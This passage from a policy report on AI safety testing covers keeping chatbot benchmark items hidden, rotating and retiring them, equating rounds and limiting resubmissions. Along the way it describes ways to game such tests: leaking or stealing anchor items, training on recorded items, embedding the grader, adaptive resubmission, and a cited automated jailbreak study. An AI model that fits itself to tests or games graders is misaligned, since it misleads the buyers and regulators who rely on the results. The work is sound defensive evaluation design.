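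Manufacturers also learn in advance what scores they will need. In December 2023, the programme's board approved the star thresholds for 2026 (Euro NCAP, 2023). In the 2018 review, the organizers based thresholds on recent cars' results and forecasts for new cars. They also halved the largest penalty in one new crash test for its first two years, so that manufacturers could learn from a bad result before it counted in full.

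The timetable slipped during the COVID-19 pandemic. ACEA, the European carmakers' association, asked for a two-year delay to the 2022 update, according to MarkLines' *ACEA asks Euro NCAP to delay 2022 protocol*. Euro NCAP extended the 2020–2021 period by one year. Its Australasian counterpart, ANCAP, also delayed its 2022 changes by a year, carsales reported. Because the dates were public, everyone could see how long the delay was and who had asked for a longer one.

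Ratings expire too. A rating now lasts for the rest of the three-year period in which Euro NCAP tested the car, plus two more periods. Ratings for cars tested from January 2026 to December 2028 all expire at the end of 2034, so they last between six and nine years. Every year the manufacturer has to confirm that the car's hardware and software are unchanged or that any changes meet the programme's criteria. If it doesn't, Euro NCAP suspends the rating.

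A buyer can undo all this by ignoring rating dates. Fleet Auto News warns companies that a five-star-only buying policy is worthwhile only if it refers to the year of the rating. In January 2023 the Toyota Prado lost its ANCAP rating because nobody had tested a new model within six years. A contract for an AI product should likewise specify both the required score and how recent the test result must be.

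Three years would be too long for most AI tests. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice's safety chapter advised the European Commission to review and update the chapter regularly, for example every two years. They would allow emergency updates with immediate effect only in very rare cases, and wanted the AI Office to issue guidance in the meantime. That pace is reasonable for a chapter that names no test. Individual benchmarks stop being useful sooner, which is why Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed reviewing theirs every six months. An AI rule can use both intervals, the longer one for the legal text and the shorter one for the list of tests.

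### Triggers for early retirement

A test may stop working before its expiry date, so the rule should also state which events bring the date forward. The commonly suggested trigger, most products scoring above 95 percent, would not work for Harm-1000. Its pass mark already requires 98 percent of answers to be harmless, so every approved product would exceed 95 percent on the first day.

The agency would do better to treat high scores as a reason to investigate. If nine in ten products pass in two successive rounds, for example, it could commission a new, equivalent test and compare the results. It would retire the old test if approved products did clearly worse on the new one, after allowing for any difference in difficulty.

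The size of that gap depends on how precisely the agency can measure it. Suppose the agency runs both tests, each with 1,000 items, on ten approved products and five older chatbots that nobody fitted to the test. If the approved products give harmful answers to about 1.5 percent of the old items and 3.5 percent of the new ones, the margin of error on the average gap is about 1 percentage point. A trigger of half a point would often go off by chance. Testing more older chatbots would reduce the margin of error most, because most of the uncertainty comes from their results.

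Retirement triggers can be abused. A supplier that keeps failing a test could leak its items to get it retired, and the test's owner might conceal a leak to keep the test on the list. The agency can discourage deliberate leaks by holding reserve items, written to the same specification, and switching to them as soon as a leak is found. It can guard against concealment by making its own yearly comparison.

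The old and new tests should run side by side, perhaps for six months in the case of a chatbot. During that time the agency could require results on both but count only the old one. This gives suppliers notice and helps the agency decide where to set the new pass mark. If the agency let suppliers choose between the tests, those with weak products would choose the easier one. After a serious leak, the agency can't wait for the overlap period to end, because the old results no longer mean much.

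Existing approvals are harder to handle for AI than for encryption hardware. NIST can separate old systems from new ones, but many chatbots run on the supplier's computers, and an update reaches every customer on the same day. An approval should therefore apply to one version and end when the supplier substantially changes it, even if the test is still on the list.

### A model clause

The health ministry could combine these choices in its chatbot contract as follows. "Authority" means the ministry, and Annex A would list each hazard and its limit.

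> The assistant shall give harmful answers to at most 2% of harmful requests and refuse at most 5% of legitimate ones. The supplier shall pass a test on the Authority's list, in the edition listed when the Authority invited bids, or an equivalent test. A listed test shall have evidence of validity, an operator independent of suppliers, hidden items, coverage of every hazard in Annex A, yearly maintenance, and proof that unsafe products still fail it. A supplier using an equivalent test shall name it beforehand, disclose all results, and prove that it meets the conditions for a listed test and is no easier to pass. Each listing ends after 24 months. The Authority shall end it earlier if items leak, maintenance stops, or a yearly check shows approved products scoring more than 1 percentage point lower on new items of equal difficulty. Until it lists a replacement, the Authority shall use reserve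 items or expert evaluators. Products approved under a retired test may stay in use for 12 months, but the Authority shall retest them within three months of a leak or failed check.

If someone posts the Harm-1000 items online in the tenth month, the ministry takes the test off its list, gives new bidders the reserve items and retests approved products within three months. Retesting ten products at €20,000 each costs €200,000. A supplier that leaked the items to escape the test would gain nothing, because the reserve items are just as hard. If nobody reports the leak, the ministry may not find out until its yearly check, and unsafe products could pass in the meantime.

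If the test's owner closes, maintenance stops and the listing ends. Approved products can stay in use for a year because the closure is no evidence against them. New products must be tested with reserve items or by expert evaluators, but the ministry may have no right to use the reserve items once the owner is gone. The clause can't solve this because it binds only the supplier. Before listing any test, the ministry should sign a separate agreement with the owner that puts a copy of the items in safekeeping and lets the ministry keep using them after a closure.

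**A supplier proposes another test.** The supplier names Guard-1000 before running it, and the laboratory compares the two tests and finds that a pass mark of 12 would be as strict as 20 on Harm-1000. The ministry can accept Guard-1000 with that mark and add it to the list, so that other suppliers can use it in later tenders. The clause sets no deadline for the decision, so a slow official could let bidding close before answering. The tender documents should therefore set one deadline for proposing a test and another for the ministry's answer.

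## Running hidden and rotating tests

The health ministry's contract accepts only hidden tests, in which someone other than the supplier holds the items and runs the test. In a rotating test, the operator replaces the items on a schedule but keeps the same specification.

The ministry should keep the test items secret and rotate them. Secrecy keeps suppliers from training on the items, and rotation limits the damage if they leak. But new items cost money, may be harder or easier than the old ones, and can't reveal a harm that the specification leaves out.

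### From the specification to retired items

Suppose the ministry tests chatbots every three months with 500 harmful requests and fails any product that gives more than 10 harmful answers (2 percent). The work has six steps, and the last four recur every round.

1. Write a specification that fixes the hazards, the number of items for each, the languages and styles, and the rules for grading answers.
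2. Build an item bank, which is a stock of reviewed items several times larger than one round needs.
3. Draw the items for the round at random from each hazard.
4. Run the test where suppliers can't read or record the items.
5. Adjust the results for any difference in difficulty from earlier rounds.
6. Retire the used items, so that they never count again.

MLCommons followed the first three steps on a large scale for its AILuminate safety benchmark. According to *AILuminate* (2025), three companies wrote new prompts, spread evenly over 12 hazards and two kinds of user. Naive users ask for harmful help outright, while knowledgeable ones try a simple trick, such as posing as a safety researcher. MLCommons then drew 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official prompts at random from the same pool. It keeps the official prompts confidential and holds others in reserve, which it can rotate into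 the official set to check for overfitting.

Developers may use the practice prompts to find faults. According to the paper, a tenth of them are public and developers can request the rest, although MLCommons says on its website that all 12,000 are public.

AILuminate's practice and hidden prompts come from the same pool and should be about equally hard, so a clearly better score on the practice prompts suggests that the product has been fitted to them. If a product gives harmful answers to about 1 percent of prompts, sets of this size are large enough to detect a gap of roughly a quarter of a percentage point. A buyer who relies on an AILuminate grade should ask for the scores on both sets.

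Skipping the sixth step saves money because items can be reused, but it also lets suppliers train on the test. Suppose the ministry returned used items to a bank of 5,000. Each round would expose a tenth of the bank, and a supplier that recorded everything would have about 65 percent of the items after ten rounds. If the supplier's chatbot gives harmful answers to 3 percent of requests, training it to refuse all the recorded items would reduce its expected failures in the next round from 15 to about 5. The chatbot would then pass about 98 percent of the time.

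Retiring every item means writing 2,000 new ones a year, which costs €200,000 at €100 per item, including review. The ministry can keep the cost down by testing all suppliers in the same week with the same 500 items. With ten suppliers, the items for each round then cost €5,000 per product. If every supplier chose its own date and got its own fresh items, the items for each test would cost €50,000.

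### What 500 items can show

Chance affects a hidden test as much as a public one. With 500 items and a limit of 10 failures, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1 percent will wrongly fail about 1 time in 75, and one with a true rate of 3 percent will wrongly pass about 1 time in 9. The table shows how these errors change with the number of items when the limit stays at 2 percent.

| Items | Failures allowed | Chance that a 1% chatbot fails | Chance that a 3% chatbot passes |
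|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 7.9% | 42% |
| 500 | 10 | 1.3% | 11.5% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.15% | 3.3% |
| 2,000 | 40 | Less than 0.01% | 0.4% |

The ministry could also make the limit stricter. With 500 items and only 6 failures allowed, the chatbot with a 3 percent failure rate would pass less than 1 percent of the time. But the chatbot with a 1 percent failure rate would fail the test 24 percent of the time, so the ministry would reject many good products. Using more items would reduce both errors. Going from 500 to 1,000 would cost another €50,000 a round, which is probably worth it if unsafe products could do serious harm. However many items it uses, the test will often misjudge a chatbot whose true failure rate is very close to 2 percent.

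These figures assume that a product fails each item independently. Writers who need thousands of items often produce several versions of one idea. If the 500 items are 100 requests in five wordings each, and a product treats all five wordings alike, the errors are those in the table's first row. So the ministry should count separate ideas when it pays for items.

A test needs more prompts if it has a limit for each hazard than if it has one limit overall. AILuminate's top grade, "Excellent", allows harmful answers to at most 0.1 percent of prompts, which is 12 in the full official set but only 1 in the 1,000 prompts for each hazard. A product whose true rate of harmful answers on one hazard is 0.3 percent, three times the limit, would still be graded "Excellent" on that hazard about a fifth of the time.

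Adding test items doesn't reduce grading errors. AILuminate uses a group of language models to grade answers, and its developers consider grading errors the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. They designed the grader to miss few harmful answers, so it flags many harmless ones. In the ministry's case, if a grader wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless answers, a chatbot that gave harmful answers 1 percent of the time would appear to do so about 2 percent of the time. Its chance of passing would then be little better than even, whether the test had 500 items or 50,000. Before paying for more items, the ministry should have people check a sample of the grader's decisions.

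### Putting rounds on a common scale

New items are rarely exactly as hard as old ones. Test writers use up the obvious requests first, and later ones may be stranger or subtler. Equating means adjusting results so that passing is equally hard in every round.

Examination boards often adjust for differences in difficulty between rounds by using anchor items, which appear in more than one round. Suppose the ministry adds 100 typical items from the first round to the second and doesn't count them towards the result. On average, ten products fail 2.0 percent of the anchors and 2.6 percent of the 500 new items. The anchors represent the first round, so the new items are 2.6 ÷ 2.0 = 1.3 times as hard, and the limit should rise from 10 failures to 13.

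Anchors are the items most worth stealing, because they affect the pass mark. If every supplier had obtained them, their products might fail only 1.0 percent of the anchors. The ministry would conclude that the new items were 2.6 times as hard and raise the limit to 26. A chatbot that fails 4 percent of the new items would have about a 6 percent chance of passing under the correct limit, but more than a 90 percent chance under the inflated one.

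A leak to one supplier does less damage. If one product in ten failed no anchors and the others were unaffected, the limit would rise only to 14. But a leaked anchor stays useful for as long as the operator keeps it, not just for one round like an ordinary item. The operator can replace some anchors every round and watch for any that suddenly become easier than the rest.

Anchors also give imprecise results when failures are rare. In the example, the ten products together fail only 20 anchors, so the new items could be from 0.8 to 2.1 times as hard as the old ones, and the correct limit could be anywhere between 8 and 21.

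The ministry can also use reference chatbots to compare the difficulty of rounds, as it would to check for fitting or to approve an equivalent test. It should keep several chatbots with weak safeguards on its own computers and run them on both sets of items. If five of them each fail about 20 percent of 500 items, the ministry has about 500 failures from each set and can estimate the difference in difficulty to within about 11 percent. With this method, no supplier sees any repeated items. But requests that are hard for a weak chatbot may not be hard for a good one, so the ministry should still compare the result with a few anchors.

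AILuminate uses this kind of comparison in its grades. Every grade except "Excellent" depends on a product's rate of harmful answers divided by the rate for a reference system. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good". If the product's rate is 1.2 percent and the reference system's is 2 percent, the ratio is 0.6. If harder prompts raised both rates by 30 percent, to 1.56 and 2.6 percent, the ratio would stay the same. Much of the grader's bias also cancels out, because the same grader judges both systems.

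The reference comes from the two best-scoring models that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. MLCommons uses the worse of their two scores and expects it to improve over time. A rule that required a "Good" grade would therefore have a pass mark that rose or fell with the safety of these small open models. Suppliers would have to keep up as the models became safer, but a product could lose its grade without changing.

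Small errors can build up when an operator links each round only to the one before. If every link has an independent error of 10 percent, the typical error after nine links is about 30 percent. The ministry can prevent most of this drift by keeping the same reference chatbots for several years and linking each round directly to the first.

### How repeated submissions wear out a test

A hidden test can wear out even if nobody leaks an item, because every score gives the supplier some information about the items.

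Suppose a hidden test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions. A supplier submits 100 programs that answer at random, each of which always gives the same answer to the same question. By luck, some score slightly above 50 percent and others slightly below. The supplier reverses the answers of the programs that scored below 50 percent, then builds a product that gives whichever answer most of the 100 programs now give. Because the product is built from random answers, it would score only 50 percent on new questions, but it would score about 53 percent on the hidden test. If the hidden test had 1,000 questions, the product would score about 60 percent on it.

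The gain comes mostly from using earlier scores to build the final product. If the supplier had just kept the best of the 100 programs it submitted, it would have scored only about 51 percent on the 10,000 questions.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives a general rule for how many test items are needed to score repeated submissions accurately. If the supplier fixes all its submissions in advance, the number of items needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If each submission can depend on earlier scores and the operator reports exact scores, the number of items may have to grow in proportion to the number of submissions.

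Turned around, this shows how large the error can become for a test with *n* items and *k* submissions.

| Submissions | Error grows like | With *n* = 10,000 and *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | √(ln *k* / *n*) | 2.1 percentage points |
| Chosen in the light of earlier scores | √(*k* / *n*) | 10 percentage points |

The second formula can be understood by dividing up the items. One safe way to handle 100 submissions is to split the 10,000 items into 100 separate tests of 100 items each, which gives each test an error on the order of 1/√100, or 10 percentage points. Reusing all 10,000 items every time may be no more accurate against a determined supplier, although it looks more efficient.

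An agency can use the formula to limit submissions. If it will tolerate an error of *t*, then √(*k*/*n*) can be at most *t*, so *k* can be at most *n* × *t*². With 10,000 items and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the limit is 25 submissions. At 2 points it is 4, and at 1 point it is 1. If suppliers had to fix their submissions in advance, a tolerance of 3 points would allow about 8,100 submissions.

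These limits are cautious because the formulas leave out constant factors. In the guessing example, the actual gain was about a third of √(*k*/*n*), which would allow ten times as many submissions. Scores near 2 percent also vary less by chance than scores near 50 percent. But an error of 1 point is large when the pass mark is 2 percent. One submission per product per round is a sensible default, with a second allowed only if the supplier can show what it fixed.

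Evidence from practice is mixed. Dwork and colleagues point to Kaggle, which runs data analysis competitions. Competitors see their scores on one hidden test throughout the contest, and Kaggle ranks their best entries on another at the end. Comparing the two sets of scores frequently reveals significant overfitting to the first test. But models ranked in much the same order on the rebuilt ImageNet test as on the heavily reused original. Most developers don't set out to exploit a hidden test as the guessing supplier does, so ordinary reuse may make a test unreliable much more slowly than the formula suggests. A supplier that needs a pass to win a large contract has more reason to exploit the test.

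The ministry can also keep a hidden test reliable for longer by telling suppliers only whether they passed. If suppliers stop once they pass, any supplier still submitting has heard only "fail", so it could have planned all its submissions in advance. The error then grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, as in the table's first row. This is a simple case of a broader argument. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) argues that short answers reveal less about hidden data and so leave less room for overfitting.

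Telling a supplier only that its product failed gives it little help in fixing the product, and the supplier may be entitled to know more. The 2015 paper offers a compromise in which the supplier first measures its product on practice data. If the hidden score is close to the practice score, the operator confirms only that they agree. If the scores differ, the operator gives the hidden score with a carefully chosen amount of random noise added. The operator can answer a huge number of these requests before the hidden data stop giving reliable scores, as long as the supplier doesn't overfit too often. This method would suit a test with matching practice and official sets, such as AILuminate.

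Neither method stops a supplier from resubmitting a bad product until it passes by luck, since every new set of items gives it another chance. The ministry could require a product that has failed once to pass two rounds in a row, which would cut the 3 percent chatbot's chance of passing on each attempt from 11.5 percent to about 1.3 percent.

### Testing a model without showing it the items first

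Most outside testers reach a commercial model through an API, an interface that lets other software send it requests. The supplier therefore receives the full text of every test item and can keep it. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) contrasts this with the SAT, the American college admission test, where pupils remember little of the test and are unlikely to spread it widely. The paper concludes that AI tests need stricter secrecy than tests for people.

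A contract can forbid the supplier from keeping the test items, but the ministry would struggle to check whether the supplier had complied. The supplier could instead hand over the model, but few companies would risk letting an outsider copy their most valuable product.

A pilot in August 2026 avoided both risks. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe how Google DeepMind and outside organizations ran confidential prompts on a Gemini model inside a secure enclave. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer meant to keep its contents hidden even from the machine's operator. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts. According to the non-profit OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the model's responses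 either. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the prompts came from unreleased sets held by MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

The pilot shows that the method works with a real commercial model and real secret test items. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in 2024 used only public material and GPT-2. However, the pilot's enclave ran on Google's own cloud, and the reports on the pilot come from organizations that took part. A regulator that adopted the method would want an independent expert to inspect the enclave, and might prefer that the enclave run on another company's computers.

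An enclave also doesn't guarantee that the supplier has submitted the product the public uses. A commercial chatbot usually combines a model with filters and other safeguards. The ministry can check for differences by sending a few spare items through the ordinary interface and comparing the results with those from the enclave. It should then discard those items.

If no enclave is available, the ministry should treat each item as public once a supplier's computers have received it. It can still get one good result from each item by testing every supplier before any has time to retrain.

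The grader should be kept secret too. MLCommons does not disclose which models grade answers in AILuminate or how it combines their decisions. A supplier that had the grader could build it into its product and block every answer that the grader would mark as harmful. The product would then get a perfect score but still give harmful answers that the grader misses.

### Unknown samples in medical laboratories

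Medical laboratories in the United States have taken rotating tests under federal rules for more than 30 years. An approved testing programme sends each laboratory samples whose contents it doesn't know, and the laboratory reports what it finds. For bacteriology, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty* requires at least five samples in each round and at least three rounds a year. The content must vary over time but represent the major groups of medically important bacteria. The rules set the size, timing and coverage of the test, and the programme chooses the samples.

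The programme must also establish the right answer before it grades a sample. The right answer is the one given by at least 80 percent of ten or more referee laboratories, or by at least 80 percent of all participants. If neither group reaches that level of agreement, the programme may leave the sample out. An AI test could likewise leave out requests when experts can't agree on whether they are harmful.

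Laboratories can't improve their scores by reporting every organism they can think of. If a sample contains one organism and a laboratory reports both that organism and one that isn't there, the laboratory scores 50 percent. The ministry's limit on refusing legitimate requests serves the same purpose.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition* on enrolment and the testing of samples includes rules against cheating. Staff must test the samples with the same methods, and the same number of times, as patients' specimens. The laboratory's director and the person who does the testing must attest to this, and the laboratory must keep its records for two years. Laboratories may not discuss results with each other before the deadline. A laboratory that intentionally sends a sample elsewhere for analysis can lose its certification for at least a year. Each laboratory must also stay with one programme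 for a year before moving to another, so it can't switch after every bad result.

The pass mark in bacteriology is 80 percent, and a laboratory that misses it in two rounds out of three can face sanctions. Each round has only five samples. If each sample were simply right or wrong, a laboratory that gets 70 percent of samples right would still pass a single round 53 percent of the time. Over three rounds, it would have a 46 percent chance of failing at least twice, compared with 2 percent for a laboratory that gets 90 percent right. Repeated rounds protect good laboratories from bad luck, but they are slow to catch a mediocre one. AI test items cost far less to send than bacteria, so a ministry does not need to accept such a small sample.

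The samples can arrive by post as part of a known programme, so staff may well know that they are being tested, as a language model may recognize a benchmark. The federal rules punish special treatment of the samples rather than disguising them. An AI contract could also penalize special treatment, and require the supplier to test the version the public uses, with the usual settings, and keep a full record. An executive who has to sign a statement that the supplier met these requirements has a personal reason to check.

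### New tests in the United States and China

NIST has begun to build a general hidden test for AI. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map*, released on 24 July 2026, describes a programme that tests models on "sequestered" data, which neither the public nor the developers can see. Outside organizations can supply a dataset and a task, and developers can volunteer their models. NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases and eventually offer hundreds of combinations of tasks, datasets and fields.

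NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three tests, all of which combine images and text.

| Task | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny devices that confine single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variations in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognizing public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

NIST posts the results of every system and names the organization that submitted it. This should discourage suppliers from submitting many versions and advertising only the luckiest result, because customers would see the failures too. NIST also promises to report the uncertainty of each score.

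The programme is still too new to name in a rule. At launch it had results from only one model, which NIST had included as an example. None of the three tasks measures how a chatbot responds to harmful requests. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns that results on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones, and that NIST does not endorse any product it tests. For now, a ministry could make better use of AITE as a data provider, supplying its own hidden items for NIST to run if NIST accepted the task.

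China requires tests to be rotated but not kept secret. Its national standard for generative AI services, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard lists 31 types of risk, including violating privacy and inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. At least 90 percent of a sample of a service's output must be free of all of them.

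An appendix marked "for reference" describes how to measure this. The supplier builds its own question banks and updates each at least once a month.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that cover all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
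| Questions the service should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The standard names no benchmark, so no single set of questions can become fixed across the industry. The third bank prevents a service from passing by refusing everything. The main sample is large enough that a service that gave unacceptable answers to 12 percent of such questions would pass only about 3 percent of the time.

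Because suppliers write their own questions, they can choose easy ones without breaking any numerical rule, and their results aren't comparable. The standard also suggests that suppliers use a bank of risky questions to optimize their models. A supplier that trained and assessed its model on the same questions would learn very little from the result. The monthly update offers limited protection because the appendix doesn't say how many questions have to change, so a supplier could replace a few and keep the rest for years.

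The standard also sets no separate pass mark for each risk. The bank needs only 50 questions on each of the more political and discriminatory risks and 20 on each of the others. If a bank had 2,000 questions, a service that failed all 50 on one risk would lose about 2.5 percentage points and could still pass.

A regulator could keep the useful part of this approach by adding hidden questions. Suppliers would maintain their question banks and test themselves every month, while an independent laboratory would occasionally test them on new questions covering the same list of risks. A supplier whose own results were much better than the laboratory's would have to explain the difference.

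### Blind spots that every round shares

Every round follows the same specification, so a harm that it omits can go unchecked for years.

AILuminate's developers acknowledge that their test uses single prompts instead of long conversations, and that neither of its two kinds of user is an expert who adapts an attack to a particular system. In an exploratory study for the project, the company PRISM Eval refined prompts automatically against a target model, and the success rate rose from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five steps. Because the study was exploratory, the exact figures matter less than the size of the increase. Techniques that worked on one system were often less effective on another. Testing with new prompts from the same fixed pool would not have revealed any of this, even if the prompts had been kept secret.

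Economic theory suggests a partial remedy. In a 2018 model by Ederer and colleagues, described by Truong and colleagues, an employer tells a worker that it will choose at random between two weightings of several tasks. The worker can't tell which task will count more, so has to spread effort across them. In the model, this can work better than any openly announced weighting when the worker is risk-averse and knows better than the employer which tasks the worker finds easy. AI suppliers probably meet both conditions when a large contract is at stake.

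The ministry could write three extra modules, on long conversations, uploaded documents and less common languages. It would announce all three, then draw one by lot after suppliers had submitted their products. A supplier that ignored one module would have a one-in-three chance of being tested on it in any round, and an 80 percent chance at least once in four rounds. The ministry would have to write items for all three modules but would pay to run only one each round.

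Random modules cover only harms that somebody has thought of. To find others, the ministry should also pay experts to attack each product however they choose, and read the public's reports of misuse. For example, if an expert discovers that a chatbot gives dangerous instructions when asked for them as a table, the ministry can add that format to the specification, write 50 items for it and test every supplier on them in the next round.

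## Deciding how much of a test to disclose

After hiding its test items, the health ministry still has to decide how much else to reveal. It could publish the hazards, the grading rules and every product's score, or tell each supplier only whether its product passed.

Suppliers can reasonably expect to know what a test requires, because they can't follow a rule they haven't seen. Outsiders must also be able to check the tester's work. When Hobbhahn and colleagues published scores for 33 models, readers could see that one small, old model had an implausibly high mathematics score. Publishing only a list of the models above the threshold would have hidden the error. A secret test can also treat one supplier unfairly without anyone noticing. For example, its grader might count every answer that names a chemical as harmful, and so fail a chatbot that explains its refusals in detail.

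### When to announce what the test will cover

In a 2006 paper, *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, the economist Edward Lazear worked out when secrecy produces more effort. He starts with police on a long road. If the police announce where they will be, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If the police hide, drivers face a small chance of a fine on every mile. Drivers then slow down everywhere if that chance multiplied by the fine outweighs the benefit of speeding, and don't slow down at all if it doesn't.

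The ministry has the same choice. Suppose its contract lists 12 hazards, but the ministry can afford to test only three in each round. Fixing each hazard costs the supplier €100,000, and the ministry deducts a fixed sum for each tested hazard on which the product fails. The table shows how many hazards the supplier will fix.

| Deduction per failed hazard | Ministry announces the three hazards | Ministry draws three in secret |
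|---|---|---|
| €50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| €200,000 | 3 | 0 |
| €600,000 | 3 | 12 |

Under the secret draw, each hazard has a one-in-four chance of being in the test. A deduction of €600,000 therefore costs the supplier an average of €150,000 for each hazard it leaves alone, which is more than the cost of fixing it. A deduction of €200,000 costs only €50,000 on average, so the supplier fixes nothing. The secret draw starts to give the supplier a financial reason to fix hazards when the deduction reaches €400,000. A ministry that can't raise the deduction that far could test more hazards instead. With a deduction of €200,000, testing seven would be enough.

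Suppliers differ, which complicates the choice. If a second supplier has to spend €200,000 to fix each hazard, a secret draw won't lead it to fix any, even at €600,000, while an announcement will lead it to fix three. Lazear draws a similar conclusion about schools, where pupils who find learning hard may learn more when the test is predictable, and strong pupils may learn more when it isn't. The ministry could test the most serious hazards every time, tell suppliers so, and choose the others by lot.

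Drivers in the model know the speed limit and the fine, but not where the police are. The model therefore supports hiding which of the 12 hazards a round will cover, but gives no reason to hide the list itself.

### When vagueness reduces gaming

The ministry's plan to draw one of three extra modules by lot follows the 2018 model by Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer.

Suppose a supplier has ten engineers to divide between long conversations and uploaded documents. Each engineer adds 1.2 points to the score on conversations or 1 point to the score on documents. If the ministry pays €5,000 for every point on either test, the supplier puts all ten on conversations and earns €60,000.

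Now suppose the ministry picks one test at random and pays €10,000 a point on that test alone. If the supplier put ten engineers on conversations, it would earn either €120,000 or nothing, which is still €60,000 on average. If it divided its effort so that both scores were equal, it would earn about €54,500 whichever test the ministry picked. A supplier that dislikes risk may well give up €5,500 on average to be sure of that payment, and the ministry would then get work on both tasks.

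The method has limits. If each engineer added 2 points on conversations, balancing the two scores would cost the supplier a third of its average payment, and more suppliers would gamble. Ederer, Holden and Meyer find that uncertainty works best when the employer needs both tasks done well and the worker only slightly prefers one of them. Uncertainty also makes the worker bear more risk for each unit of effort. A supplier may raise its price to cover that risk, and a small company that can't survive a bad draw may not bid.

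This kind of uncertainty is also much narrower than ordinary vagueness, because the worker knows both possible payment rules. An official who tells bidders only that "safety will be considered" leaves them to guess how, and a bidder with contacts in the ministry may guess better than the rest.

### How the Federal Reserve opened its stress tests

US banks have fought over the same question for years. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, regularly estimates how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. Each year it writes a new scenario and runs it through its own statistical models, along with data on each bank's loans and investments. The 2026 round covered 32 banks. In that year's scenario, unemployment peaked at 10 percent, house prices fell by about 30 percent and commercial property prices fell by 39 percent, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer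 for 2026 round of tests* (2026).

The results help determine how much capital, or shareholders' money that can absorb losses, each bank needs. Suppose a bank's capital equals 12 percent of its risk-weighted assets, and the models show it falling to 8.5 percent. The Fed adds that 3.5-point fall and a year's planned dividends, say 0.5 points, to a basic minimum of 4.5 percent, so the bank needs 8.5 percent, before any extra requirement for the very largest banks. If its risk-weighted assets are $500 billion, cutting the projected fall by half a point would free $2.5 billion for its shareholders.

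For years the Fed published its scenarios but described its models in too little detail for banks to reproduce the results. When it considered disclosing more in 2017, it warned that banks could rearrange their holdings to look safer without being safer. It also feared that banks would copy its models instead of building their own, creating a "model monoculture" in which every bank might miss the same risks.

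One mistake in the Fed's model could cause both problems. Suppose the model projects losses of 4 percent on one type of loan and 6 percent on another, but the true figure is 6 percent for both. A bank with $50 billion in each type would have projected losses of $5 billion. If the bank could see the model, it could move everything into the first type and cut the projection to $4 billion, while its true losses stayed at $6 billion. If every bank did this, they would all hold the type of loan whose losses the model underestimates.

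The banks objected that secret models made their capital requirements hard to predict. In December 2024 the Fed said it would revise the tests. Within days, industry groups whose members include JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs sued the Fed. They argued that the models and scenarios set binding requirements, so the Fed should have let the public comment on them as it does on other rules.

In October 2025, the Fed's staff asked its board to publish the stress-test models, the scenarios for 2026 and the principles for designing scenarios for public comment (Federal Reserve, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, 2025). In February 2026, the Fed adopted scenarios much like the ones it had proposed (Federal Reserve, 2026). It also left banks' capital buffers unchanged until 2027, when it could calculate them with models that took the comments into account.

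The Fed's board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed will invite comments on its scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. According to the fullest account, 鲍's Chinese-language *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the yearly comments on models cover material changes, and the averaging starts in 2028. The Fed expects capital requirements to change about half as much from year to year. Averaging alone would have that effect if each year's result were independent of the last.

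Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the changes, warned that they would weaken the tests and so make banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, wants the Fed to stop setting capital requirements with the tests and instead use them as a flexible way to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. All the large banks had passed again in 2026 and then returned a record amount of money to shareholders.

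Nobody can yet tell whether Barr is right, because the Fed has not set any capital buffers under the new system. But public comment has a predictable bias. A bank will complain if the model overstates the losses on its loans but has no reason to if the model understates them. If only banks study the models closely, the corrections will tend to reduce capital requirements. The Fed needs comments from academics and critics, who have less money to spend on the work.

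Consultation can also slow changes to a model. In the 2000s, another US regulator published its full stress test for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found in a 2015 study that the regulator never re-estimated the model and that the assumed fall in house prices was too mild. The government had to take over both companies in September 2008. An agency that has to consult the public before it updates a model has a reason to put the update off, though openness didn't cause this failure by itself.

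An easier lesson from the Fed is to publish a test only after fixing what will be tested. The Fed tests the assets that a bank held on a set date, and it used to publish the scenario after that date, when banks could no longer change which holdings would be tested. Asking for comments on the scenario means publishing it sooner, so in 2025 the Fed proposed moving the date from 31 December to 30 September. The ministry likewise plans to draw modules only after suppliers have submitted their products.

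The comparison with banks has limits. A bank has to buy and sell real assets to exploit a published model, which costs money and exposes it to new risks. An AI supplier that obtains test items or a copy of the grader needs only some extra training to exploit them. A ministry that publishes as much as the Fed should therefore expect more gaming than the Fed does.

### A classified benchmark for cyber capability

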